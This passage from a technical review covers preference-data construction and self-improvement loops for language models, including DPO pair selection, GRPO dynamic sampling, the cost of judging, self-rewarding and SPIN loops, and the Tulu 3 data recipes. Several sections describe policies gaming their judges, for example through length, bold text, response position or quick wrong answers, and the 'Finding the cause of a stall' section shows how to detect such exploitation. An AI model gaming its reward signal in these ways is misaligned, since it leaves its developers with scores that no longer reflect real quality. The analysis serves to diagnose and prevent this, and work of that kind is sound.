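Some of those outliers are probably the judge's errors. Take the bell-curve judge again, whose errors have standard deviation $s$, and suppose that true quality also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation $q$. For a response that scores $z$ above the mean, the expected error is

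$$\frac{s^2}{q^2 + s^2}\, z.$$

With $q = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, a fifth of the top-scoring response's apparent lead over the mean is error, which averages 0.26 points for the best of five responses and 0.66 for the best of 400. This error arises because the judge tends to overrate the response it scores highest and underrate the one it scores lowest. In this model, however, the true quality of the top-scoring response also rises, from 1.0 to 2.7 points above the mean, so more samples still make the pair's label more reliable.

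Rare, large errors are more harmful. Suppose the judge misreads one response in 100 and scores it far below the others. With five samples, 5 percent of prompts include a misread response, but with 400 samples 98 percent do. The lowest-scored response, which is the one rejected, is then usually an ordinary response that the judge misread. If the judge tends to misread responses in an unusual format, for example, the policy also learns to avoid that format. Rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean instead avoids most of these cases.

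Alternatively, the worst responses may really have been terrible, for example because the text broke down halfway. The label would then be correct, but the policy would be learning to avoid something it writes only once in several hundred tries. The results fit either explanation. Xiao and colleagues propose that the wide score gap saturates the DPO loss and leads to overfitting. That loss depends on the policy's implicit rewards, not on the reward model's scores, but best-against-worst pairs did produce the lowest training loss, so they were easy for the policy to tell apart.

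For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of five random ones. With this method, AlpacaEval 2 scores mostly rose as the number of samples increased to 200, but large increases in sampling led to small gains. Their run with 400 samples, which paired the best response with one two standard deviations below the mean, scored 49.1. Their own run with five samples scored 45.2, and they quote 48.2 for an earlier group's run with five. Using 80 times as many samples therefore added between one and four points. On GSM8K, scores stayed between 75 and 77 percent with anywhere from five to 200 samples.

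Other researchers disagree about whether pairs should differ a lot or only slightly. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives an ideal source of rejected responses for the case where the chosen ones come from the reference model. If $\pi^*$ is the policy that the developer wants, the rejected responses should come from

$$\pi_l(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

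Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time and the developer wants 95 percent. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal source of rejected responses is right 46 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is right 77 percent of the time, so the generator would need to be only slightly weaker than the policy. A much weaker generator would push the policy past the target, as happened with the bolded sections. The formula assumes unlimited data and training to completion. With limited data and a noisy judge, the developer needs a wider gap between the generator and the policy to make the labels reliable.

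### Choosing prompts by variance

Responses also vary more for some prompts than for others. Guo and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt from the policy, scored them with a reward model and calculated each prompt's preference variance. They then trained with DPO on pairs of the best and worst responses, using the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores.

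| Policy and prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

Guo and colleagues put the standard error at one to two points, so some of these differences could be chance, but the high-variance half did best in all four rows and in all four comparisons on Arena-Hard. The differences between halves are small compared with the gain from training at all. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 24.8, and even the low-variance half of UltraFeedback raised its score by ten points.

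Outliers may also explain why preference variance beat the simpler rule of selecting prompts by the gap between the best and worst scores. If five responses score 0, 0, 0, 0 and −10, the gap is 10 but the preference variance is only 0.10, because most pairs are tied. Scores of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 have a smaller gap but twice the preference variance. On both datasets, the advantage over the gap rule in length-corrected score was largest with the middle-sized reward model, so the results don't support Guo and colleagues' claim that the advantage widens with their smallest and least reliable one.

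One experiment used the response pairs that come with UltraFeedback. Training on the tenth of the prompts with the highest preference variance gave a length-corrected score of 34.3, compared with 32.5 for the full dataset. Without the length correction, the scores were 37.0 and 36.4, and the full-data run didn't exceed 36.5 at any checkpoint. These leads are within or close to the standard error, so it is safer to conclude that a tenth of the data worked about as well as all of it. The experiment didn't test a random tenth of the prompts, which might have done nearly as well.

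Guo and colleagues present this as a way to reduce the need for human labels, although UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4. The method could save human effort in other datasets, but it doesn't reduce the amount of generation, because the policy has to write five responses to every prompt before the developer knows which prompts to keep.

### Dropping and resampling tied groups

Because tied groups contribute nothing under GRPO, *DAPO* (2025) requires every group in the batch to contain at least one correct and one incorrect answer:

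$$0 < \text{number of correct answers} < G,$$

where $G$ is the group size. To meet this condition, the training system uses dynamic sampling, which *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes as oversampling and filtering. The policy answers more prompts than the batch needs, and the system discards tied groups until enough mixed ones remain.

Without a drift penalty, dropping tied groups doesn't change the direction of the average GRPO update, but it keeps the number of useful groups steady from step to step, which makes each update less noisy. *LightningRL* (2026) reports a test of dynamic sampling on a diffusion language model, which can write several tokens at once. Training remained stable with dynamic sampling, whereas without it the reward rose more slowly, levelled off lower and eventually collapsed.

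That experiment also shows a danger of filtering by variance. The policy earned reward for speed as well as accuracy, so when every answer in a group was wrong, the scores could still differ because some answers were faster. A filter based only on the total score would keep such a group, and the policy could learn to produce wrong answers quickly.

Dynamic sampling takes more compute as the policy improves. If a share $P$ of groups tie, the policy must answer $1/(1-P)$ prompts for each one kept. With groups of eight, that is 1.8 prompts when the policy solves a problem 90 percent of the time, 3.0 at 95 percent and 13 at 99 percent. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws 12 times as many prompts as the batch needs and samples 16 answers to each, so the policy generates 192 answers for every 16 that can enter the update.

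Newer methods try to avoid generating tied groups. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 methods for making generation more efficient. GRESO uses past scores to skip prompts whose responses are likely to tie. It reportedly needs up to 3.35 times fewer responses, with a final score within 0.2 points of the comparison run. VIGOR samples a few responses to each prompt, then generates the remaining responses for prompts whose scores vary. It reached its target on math with 2.3 times fewer responses. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) sets the number of samples for each question based on how many useful responses that question yielded in earlier passes through the data.

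These predictions go out of date because a prompt's success rate changes as the policy learns. KGPS, another method in the survey, increases the uncertainty of its prediction for each prompt as the policy changes. It reportedly uses 83 percent fewer responses than dynamic sampling. But, as Gholipour and colleagues point out, the methods were not tested on the same set of tasks, so the reported savings don't show which works best.

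Skipping prompts in advance can also change what the policy learns. A prompt that ties nine times in ten still contributes to plain GRPO the other time, and a filter that always skips it removes that contribution. *ReNCE* (2026) goes further by permanently removing prompts that the policy solves more than 80 percent of the time. This saves compute, but the developer won't notice if the policy later gets worse at those prompts. *ReNCE* also found that keeping only prompts with at least half the answers wrong worked better than dropping only ties. However, it uses a different loss from GRPO, so the result may not carry over to GRPO.

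Other methods select responses after generation. PODS samples a large group and trains on the subset whose scores vary most. If 8 of 64 answers are correct, a subset of 16 would contain all 8 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. Gholipour and colleagues report that PODS reached its peak accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. However, it reduces only the compute used for updates, since the policy has already generated the discarded answers. With graded scores, the subset with the most variance consists of the highest and lowest scores, so it is also more likely to include the judge's largest errors.

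For very hard prompts, *GDEPO* (2026) keeps sampling until a correct answer appears or the number of attempts reaches a limit. If the policy succeeds on average once in 100 tries, a group of eight responses has only an 8 percent chance of containing a correct answer, and it takes 69 tries to have an even chance of finding one. If the policy never succeeds, resampling can't help, and the policy needs an answer or a hint from elsewhere.

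A developer can also change the update. In self-distillation, the policy uses one of its own successful responses as the teacher. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) notes that this method can use groups in which every answer is correct, which GRPO has to discard. Self-distillation still can't learn from a group in which every answer is wrong.

### Training for diversity

Another option is to keep the policy varied, so that ties become less common. Many policy gradient methods limit how much one round of updates can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20 percent, a token at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, while one at 50 percent can rise to 60 percent, so rare tokens gain probability slowly. *DAPO* sets a higher limit for increases than for decreases, a change called Clip-Higher. Raising the limit from 20 to 30 percent would let a rare token go from 1 to 50 percent in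 about 15 rounds instead of 22.

*DAPO* also removes the penalty for drifting from the reference model, a change that *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes as further encouraging exploration. But the penalty also limits reward hacking, so removing it is safer with an accurate checker than with a reward model that the policy can learn to exploit.

In DPO, a developer can encourage diversity through the choice of pairs, for example by using the most unusual of the good responses as the chosen response instead of the one with the highest score. This lowers quality somewhat. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 responses is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, while one picked from the top five regardless of score is 1.2 above. The loss may not matter much, since Xiao and colleagues got equally good results by choosing responses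 two standard deviations above the mean instead of the best of 400. But the judge may have overrated the most unusual response, so selecting for diversity works best when the judge can reliably reject bad responses.

### A smaller generator for the same compute

A developer can also get more samples from the same compute by switching to a smaller model. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared Gemma2-9B with Gemma2-27B on math problems. Generating one token takes about $2P$ arithmetic operations for a model with $P$ parameters, so the smaller model can write three solutions with the compute the larger one needs for one. They kept the solutions with correct final answers and used them for SFT, so the weaker generator supplied good examples to imitate rather than rejected responses.

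A problem with three weak attempts is more likely to get a correct solution than one with a single strong attempt when

$$1 - (1 - p_{\text{weak}})^3 > p_{\text{strong}}.$$

If the larger model solves a problem half the time, the smaller one needs to solve it only 21 percent of the time for three attempts to match one attempt by the larger model. The same threshold applies to 30 weak attempts against 10 strong ones, because both failure rates are raised to the tenth power. If the larger model solves a problem 20 percent of the time and the smaller one 2 percent, the chance that at least one of three weak attempts succeeds is only 6 percent, so the larger model is the better choice.

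On MATH, the smaller model's coverage was 11 percent higher when it generated three solutions per problem to the larger model's one, and 6 percent higher when it generated 30 to the larger model's 10. It also produced more distinct correct solutions per problem, by 86 percent in the first setting and 125 percent in the second. But when Bansal and colleagues read samples of the solutions, the share of correct answers that came from wrong reasoning was 7 percent higher for the smaller model on MATH and 2 percent higher on GSM8K. These figures are rough because they read only 50 solutions from each model, though an automatic check of 500 solutions gave similar results.

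Training on the smaller model's solutions gave all three policies higher accuracy on MATH than training on the larger model's solutions. The gain was about 6 percent for Gemma-7B, 2 to 4 percent for Gemma2-9B and 4 to 6 percent for Gemma2-27B. The trained policies did not use wrong reasoning more often, despite the flaws in the data. When both models wrote only one solution per problem, the larger model's data was better, so the smaller model's advantage came from the extra attempts.

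The smaller model's advantage also depended on filtering solutions against known answers. Without any filter, more than 65 percent of the solutions from both Gemma models had wrong final answers, and the larger model's data was slightly better for training. Filtering with a language model judge reduced the share of wrong solutions to about 25 percent, but the larger model's data was still slightly better. To keep the costs equal, Bansal and colleagues used the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge the smaller model's solutions and Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the larger model's, so they did not test the weaker generator with the stronger judge.

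The results were different when the two Gemini models wrote the solutions. At August 2024 prices, 35 solutions from Flash cost as much as one from Pro. When the answers were known, the 35 Flash solutions covered 81 percent of the problems, while the single Pro solution covered 61 percent. Flash's data was still better when the answers were unknown, whether or not a judge filtered the solutions. Without a filter, though, two of the three policies learned more from five Flash solutions per problem than from 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong solutions.

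### When judging costs more than writing

These comparisons treat judging as free or keep its cost equal by using a weaker judge. A strong judge can cancel most of the savings from a small generator. Suppose a response has $T$ tokens and the judge processes $K$ tokens to score it, counting both what it reads and what it writes. With a generator of $P_G$ parameters and a judge of $P_J$, each judged response costs about

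$$2P_G T + 2P_J K$$

operations. Judging costs more than writing when $P_J K$ is larger than $P_G T$.

The table assumes 500-token responses from a model with either 27 or 9 billion parameters. A language model judge processes 800 tokens, including the prompt and instructions, and generates a 200-token assessment. A reward model processes the same 800 tokens but generates no text. The table shows the compute used per judged response, in trillions of operations. The last column shows the success rate the smaller model needs to match the larger model's coverage on a problem that the larger model solves half the time, assuming the judge makes no mistakes.

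| Judge | Cost with 27B generator | Cost with 9B generator | Small-model responses per large-model response | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checker | 27 | 9 | 3.0 | 21% |
| 3B reward model | 32 | 14 | 2.3 | 26% |
| 27B language model | 81 | 63 | 1.3 | 42% |
| 70B language model | 167 | 149 | 1.1 | 46% |

With the 27B judge, the smaller generator reduces total compute by only 22 percent. Even a generator that used no compute would reduce it by only a third. With the 70B judge, the smaller generator has to be almost as accurate as the larger one to be worth using.

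Judging also reduces the money saved by using a weaker generator. At 2024 rates, a 500-token response cost 0.525 cents from Pro and 0.015 cents from Flash, a 35-fold difference. If Pro judges each response with a 100-token verdict, that adds 0.105 cents, not counting the tokens it reads. Switching the generator from Pro to Flash then makes each judged response only about five times cheaper, and judging makes up 87.5 percent of the remaining cost.

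Counting operations somewhat overstates the time that judging takes, because a model can read many tokens in parallel but writes them one after another. A developer can reduce the work by showing the judge several responses at once, as Cui and colleagues did, so that it reads the prompt and instructions only once. Comparing every possible pair adds work, since five responses need five separate scores but ten pairwise comparisons, and 20 responses need 190 comparisons.

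Generating responses usually takes more compute than judging them when the responses are long chains of reasoning and an automatic checker reads only the final answer. Gholipour and colleagues found that generation took 49 percent of the time for each reinforcement learning step, or 58 percent with longer reasoning. In other studies they cite, the share ranged from 70 to more than 90 percent. A smaller generator would save the most compute in this setting, but policy gradient training requires responses from the policy itself or a close earlier version. Developers can save compute more safely by avoiding prompts whose responses are likely to all get the same score.

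## Observations of self-improvement over several rounds

A developer can repeat the loop on the improved policy. The policy now writes better responses, so it has less left to gain. Its responses are also more alike, because training has shifted probability toward the kinds of responses that won the previous round. The judge mostly had to tell good responses from bad ones in the first round, but now it often has to tell good ones from slightly better ones. When the policy is also the judge, its judgment also changes from round to round.

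### The generation-verification gap

A loop without outside help can only work if a model recognizes good answers more reliably than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurement. The judge scores each response, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. In rejection sampling, the weight is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. Let $J(f)$ be the average true quality of generator $f$'s responses, and let $f[w_g]$ be the same generator after judge $g$ has reweighted its responses. The generation-verification gap is

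$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f).$$

This is how much the judge's filtering improves the responses before any training. If the policy then learned to reproduce the filtered responses perfectly, it would improve by the same amount.

For a single prompt, write $u$ for a response's true quality. The filtered average is $\mathbb{E}[wu]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, and subtracting $\mathbb{E}[u]$ gives

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_w\,\sigma_u}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

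where $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_u$ are the standard deviations of the weights and of true quality, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. The gap closes if all the responses are equally good ($\sigma_u = 0$) or if the judge's weights have nothing to do with quality ($\rho = 0$). If the policy has learned to write bad responses that the judge likes, $\rho$ can turn negative, and another round makes the policy worse. A judge that gives every response the same score also closes the gap ($\sigma_w = 0$). When Song and colleagues had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model.

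The experiments measured the gap on math problems, using Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been pretrained. Most of the smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers. With some ways of judging, the gap divided by the room left for improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. When one model judged another's answers, the gap was larger with a stronger judge and smaller with a stronger generator, whose mistakes were harder to spot. A smaller model judging a larger one didn't always produce a positive gap.

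That result supports pairing weak generators with strong judges, but the gap is measured from the generator's own accuracy. Suppose filtering by a judge raises a weak generator's accuracy from 30 to 50 percent and a strong generator's from 70 to 75. The weak generator has the larger gap, but a developer who wants examples for SFT should still use the strong one. The larger gap is more useful for preference pairs, where the judge has to find one good response and one bad one.

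Some tasks have almost no gap. On trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, Qwen-2 72B was right 41 percent of the time, and filtering its answers improved this by less than one point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. *Mind the Gap* was an early measurement of the gap, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) examines the factual case. Checking a finished sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but it can still be too hard for a particular judge. On small puzzles, filtering raised Qwen-2 72B from 9 to 26 percent, but most models gained nothing.

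### How quickly the gap closes

Song and colleagues then repeated the loop on four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7B to 72B. Each model reasoned about whether its own answers to GSM8K problems were right, and trained on those it accepted. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. When the 7B model used a quicker check, based on the probability it assigned to the word "Correct", the gap fell to nearly zero after one round.

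Some of this decline is unavoidable. When answers are either right or wrong, filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers divided by its rate for wrong ones. A judge that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones triples the odds each round. A policy that starts at 50 percent accuracy rises to 75, 90 and then 96 percent, so its gains shrink from 25 to 15 to 6 points even though the judge's acceptance rates stay the same.

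This can't explain why loops stall while the model still gets many questions wrong. One clue is that, over the rounds, the 7B model became more likely to solve a problem in a few tries but less likely to solve it in many. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to recognize rare correct answers and settles on wrong ones.

Adding a second question to the example shows how both changes can happen together. Suppose the policy answers it correctly 10 percent of the time, and the judge mistakes a common wrong answer for the correct one, so it accepts 90 percent of wrong answers and 30 percent of correct ones. Accuracy on this question falls to 3.6 percent after one round and 1.2 percent after two. Averaged over both questions, first-try accuracy rises from 30 to 46 percent in two rounds, while coverage with 64 tries falls from nearly 100 to 77 percent. The policy would score higher on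 an ordinary benchmark, but it now rarely gives the correct answer to the second question, which a better judge could have reinforced.

Benchmarks can also overstate what the loop achieves. The 7B and 14B models improved more in the first round than their gaps allowed, because training also taught them to format answers as the benchmark required.

Combining several kinds of check can widen the gap. For Qwen-2 72B, the best single check gave a gap of 2.5 points, while accepting only answers that passed all three checks gave 3.7. The checks often disagreed, so each caught mistakes the others missed. But this was a single round of filtering, and a gap that starts wider won't necessarily last longer.

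### One model as writer and judge

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early loop of this kind, which started from Llama 2 70B and trained on preference pairs. The first of three rounds was SFT on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging responses. In the two later rounds, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. DPO then trained the model to prefer the highest-scored response to the lowest-scored one, leaving out prompts where the two tied.

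| After round | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average length in characters | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (SFT) | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
| 2 (DPO) | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| 3 (DPO) | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge without any new examples of judging, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to its general improvement at following instructions. The judging examples in round 1 had helped far more, raising agreement with human rankings from 65.1 to 78.7 percent. Agreement was measured on a fixed set of human-ranked responses, so it doesn't show whether the model stayed accurate at judging its own responses as they changed.

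The win rates are hard to interpret because responses got longer and the rates weren't corrected for length. Human raters also preferred the later models, but the raters were the researchers themselves, who compared responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. GSM8K scores fell slightly. The loop also relied partly on other models, since a separate chat model wrote the new prompts and Claude 2 helped decide when to stop each round of DPO.

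Two rounds of DPO are too few to show when such a loop stops improving. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off, and they listed longer training, other models, reward hacking and safety among the topics they had not studied. Math was a weak point from the start, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix this by having the model judge individual reasoning steps.

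A setup in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) makes the loss of diversity easy to calculate. The reward for a response is simply its log-probability under the current policy $\pi_t$. With the usual penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from $\pi_t$, the best next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

Each round therefore has the same effect on whole responses as lowering the temperature. With $\beta = 1$, answers with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent go to 78, 20 and 2 percent after one round, and to 94, 6 and less than 0.1 percent after two. Over the two rounds, accuracy rises from 60 to 94 percent if the first answer is correct, but falls from 30 to 6 percent if the second is. A model that generates critiques of its answers can do better, because a critique may identify a mistake in an answer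 that the model was likely to write. To the extent that its judgments only reflect how likely it was to write each answer, though, more rounds only make its most likely answers more probable.

### Older versions as weaker generators

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how the chosen and rejected responses changed over four rounds of self-rewarding DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. As the policy got better at writing both, the difference between their GPT-4o-mini scores shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of them became more similar.

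To fix this, Wang and colleagues kept the policy from before the loop as a second generator. For each prompt, the current and original versions each wrote seven responses, and the current version scored them all. The current version's best response became the chosen one, and the lowest-scored response from either version became the rejected one. To try to improve the chosen responses as well, they trained a temporary "future" version on these pairs, generated seven more responses with it, and used the best of these as the chosen response if it scored higher. Training the extra version doubled the work, so they ran this method for two rounds instead of four.

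| Source of the pairs for Llama-3.1-8B | Rounds | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 0 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| Current version only | 4 | 19.9 | 8.8 |
| Original version added for rejected responses | 4 | 25.7 | 13.4 |
| Future version also added for chosen responses | 2 | 27.9 | 14.6 |

The original version accounts for nearly three-quarters of the gain over the ordinary loop on AlpacaEval 2, though some of that may come from having seven more responses to choose from. The full method beat the ordinary loop by 12.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B, 5.1 on Mistral-7B, 3.1 on Llama-3.1-70B, and almost nothing on a 3B Llama model.

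The ordinary loop still gained 2.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 in its fourth round, so Wang and colleagues' description of it as collapsing is too strong for this model. They attribute the collapse to the DPO gradient vanishing when the two responses become similar.

An older version of the policy has advantages over an unrelated weak model. It costs nothing to train, it starts with the same writing habits, and the policy made its mistakes quite recently. Its weakness is that everything the policy has picked up since then distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Suppose there is no judge, and the current policy $\pi_t$ always writes the chosen response and the original policy $\pi_0$ the rejected one. The formula for DPO trained to completion becomes

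$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training continues in whatever direction the policy has already moved. With $\beta = 1$, a policy that has gone from 50 to 67 percent correct goes on to 80 and then 94 percent. But if the share of responses with too much bold text has risen from 50 to 67 percent, it keeps growing in the same way. The judge in Wang and colleagues' method weakens this effect because it selects individual responses, but only if it doesn't also score bold text higher.

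An earlier method, SPIN, has no judge at all. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, took the chosen responses from an SFT dataset and had the latest version of the policy write the rejected ones. From the second round on, they also kept the rejected responses from the round before. With a loss like DPO's and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, each completed round gives

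$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

The updates stop when the policy matches the dataset. If the dataset's answers are right 90 percent of the time and the policy's 60 percent, then with $\lambda = 2$ the policy's accuracy rises to 79, 85 and 88 percent over three updates. Here the gains shrink because the policy is approaching a target, and they would shrink even if its responses stayed as varied as the dataset's.

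Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with Zephyr, a 7B model. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, with gains of 2.7 points in the first round, 1.3 in the second and 1.0 in the last two together. Training for longer on the first round's pairs didn't match the result of a second round, so the new rejected responses mattered. OpenAI models wrote the dialogues in the dataset, so the policy was learning to prefer another model's responses to its own, although Chen and colleagues present SPIN as a way for a weak model to improve without help from a stronger one.

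In Wang and colleagues' comparison, SPIN barely improved Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval 2, from 8.7 to 8.9. This suggests that the source of the chosen responses matters. The self-rewarding loop can replace its chosen responses with better ones as the policy improves, while SPIN's stay the same. The result doesn't contradict the earlier gains Chen and colleagues found, because they used different training data and a different benchmark.

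### Judges that train with the policy

If a judge has to make finer distinctions each round, it makes sense to train it too. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes an early attempt, Meta-Rewarding, in which one model writes responses, judges them and judges its own judgments. Its developers worried that a judge that stopped improving would give less useful feedback and encourage reward hacking.

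*SERL* (Self-Examining Reinforcement Learning; Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B as both generator and judge. The model writes four responses to a prompt and compares each of the six possible pairs four times, twice in each order. A response gets more reward the more comparisons it wins. A judgment gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with the overall ranking from all the comparisons, and −1 if it disagrees.

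SERL raised the model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 52.4 to 59.9 within 48 training steps. Without the reward for judging, the score reached only 54.5, so training the judge seems to account for most of the gain. Among the other self-improvement methods Ou and colleagues tested on the same model, Meta-Rewarding reached 54.7 and ordinary self-rewarding fell slightly to 51.3, though both ran without their usual initial SFT stage.

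The judge is rewarded for consistency, so a judge that always prefers the longer response earns the full reward even when the longer response is worse. Ou and colleagues added a rule that counts only comparisons between responses of similar length and gives shorter winners more credit. The average summary stayed near 600 tokens with this rule, but quickly grew past 1,000 without it.

The judge can exploit position in the same way. If it sees each pair in only one order and always picks the second response, its verdicts form a perfectly consistent ranking. If it sees every pair in both orders, that habit makes all four responses tie, and the judgments earn no reward. In the run without the swapped order, the judge developed a preference for the second response, and the AlpacaEval 2 score reached only 54.0. The two fixes work because the researchers knew about these biases beforehand. A judge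 that consistently favors a confident tone, for example, would still earn the full reward.

Ranking can also hide a loss of variation. Suppose the four responses are equally good and the judge decides every comparison by a coin toss. Each response takes part in 12 comparisons, and its number of wins still varies by about 1.7 in either direction. Like GRPO, SERL divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges these chance differences to the usual size. The updates would look normal even though there was nothing left to learn from the comparisons.

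A small experiment shows more clearly how a judge and policy drift together. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, replaced text with sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight. With only 4,096 possible responses, Sarr could calculate true quality, diversity and the judge's accuracy exactly. The policy and judge were small neural networks, and the judge at first partly agreed with a hidden measure of true quality.

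True quality rose in the first round and then barely moved. By the third round, the policy wrote nearly the same sequence every time. The judge's scores kept rising but agreed less and less with true quality.

Average true quality ended at 1.59 in the basic loop and 1.61 with a judge that never changed, so stopping the judge's drift barely helped. Updating the judge once for every ten policy updates raised it to 1.91, and adding a small set of correct labels raised it to 1.98. When the judge had continual access to true quality, the policy reached 2.21. But these are averages over five runs, one of which went badly in the basic loop, and Sarr reports the best of several settings for each remedy. The results come from a toy model without language or prompts, published on the researcher's own website. They show that the internal score can rise while true quality stalls, but they are weak evidence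 about how often this happens in large language models or how frequently developers should update their judges.

### Finding the cause of a stall

When a loop stops improving, a developer can use an outside judge or a checker to score several of the policy's responses to each prompt. If the responses are all about equally good, the loop has too little variation. An older or weaker generator, or a change in sampling, can then provide worse responses for preference pairs. In reinforcement learning, harder prompts work better because the variation has to come from the policy itself.

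If the responses still differ in quality, but those the loop's own judge prefers are no better than those it rejects, the judge can't detect the differences. A weaker generator makes the judge's task easier, but it doesn't help the judge find the best of the policy's own responses. Finding those requires a better judge, or one that checks the responses in a different way.

If scores from the loop's own judge rise while scores from the outside judge stay flat or fall, the policy is probably exploiting the loop's judge. Adding responses from an older version of the policy can make this worse. If the policy has learned to score higher by writing longer answers, the older version's answers will be shorter, so length will predict the label even better than before. In Kim and colleagues' second round, the reward model's scores rose while IFEval scores fell, which may be a case of this kind.

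These causes can also occur together, as they may have done in Wang and colleagues' ninefold drop. Take the bell-curve judge again, with errors of standard deviation $s$, and let $q$ be the standard deviation of true quality. If the judge picks the best and worst of a fixed number of responses, the true difference between them is proportional to

$$\frac{q^2}{\sqrt{q^2 + s^2}}.$$

With $s = 0.5$, this falls ninefold when $q$ falls just over fourfold, from 1 to 0.23, because the judge's errors then make up more of the difference in scores. The growing similarity between the responses is evidence of a loss of variation. But using AutoJ-13B, a separate model, as the judge instead of the policy itself also improved the results considerably, with and without the older version's responses. Llama-3.1-8B was therefore limited by its own judgment as well as by the similarity of its responses.

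## What published training recipes report

Developers who train a model for release must choose prompts, generators, a judge and training settings together. Their technical reports can show that a combination worked on hundreds of thousands of pairs, but they rarely show which choice caused the gain, because testing each separately would take many more training runs. The Allen Institute for AI has published three successive recipes in enough detail to follow how its preference data changed. In the latest, Olmo 3, the institute deliberately brought back weak generators, and outside researchers have since found a side effect.

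### Pools of generators under one judge

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes the institute's update to UltraFeedback's method. Four models drawn at random from a pool still answered each prompt, but GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 as the judge. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen response, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one, so even the second best of the four could be rejected. On some prompts, the policy wrote one of the answers, and including these prompts produced a better policy than using only other models' responses.

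The choice of judge made little difference in Tülu 3. Its developers had five language models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a policy on each set of labels. The policies' average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. New prompts helped more, but pairing UltraFeedback's four responses to each prompt in more ways, which expanded the dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs, did not improve the policy.

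Newer generators did help at this stage. The developers kept the prompts from three existing datasets, including UltraFeedback, and regenerated the responses and labels. Training on the new versions produced better policies than training on the originals. The final Tülu 3 mixture also beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the 8B model and 3.3 points on the 70B model. The developers suspect the 70B model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from weaker models.

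They also produced rejected responses without a weak generator. They took prompts with explicit constraints, had GPT-4o relax one constraint in each, and used a response to the relaxed prompt as the rejected one. For example, if the original asked for three sentences without commas, the relaxed prompt might ask only for three sentences. The rejected response can then be fluent and accurate but still break the rule the policy should learn to follow. Adding about 20,000 of these pairs raised IFEval scores significantly and lowered the overall average only slightly.

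Training settings could matter more than any of these choices. In one set of tests on UltraFeedback, the policy started with an average score of 55.7. With the same loss and learning rate, it reached 57.3 after one pass through the data but fell to 53.4 after three. That 3.9-point difference is more than twice the range among the 14 data mixtures that *Tulu 3* lists.

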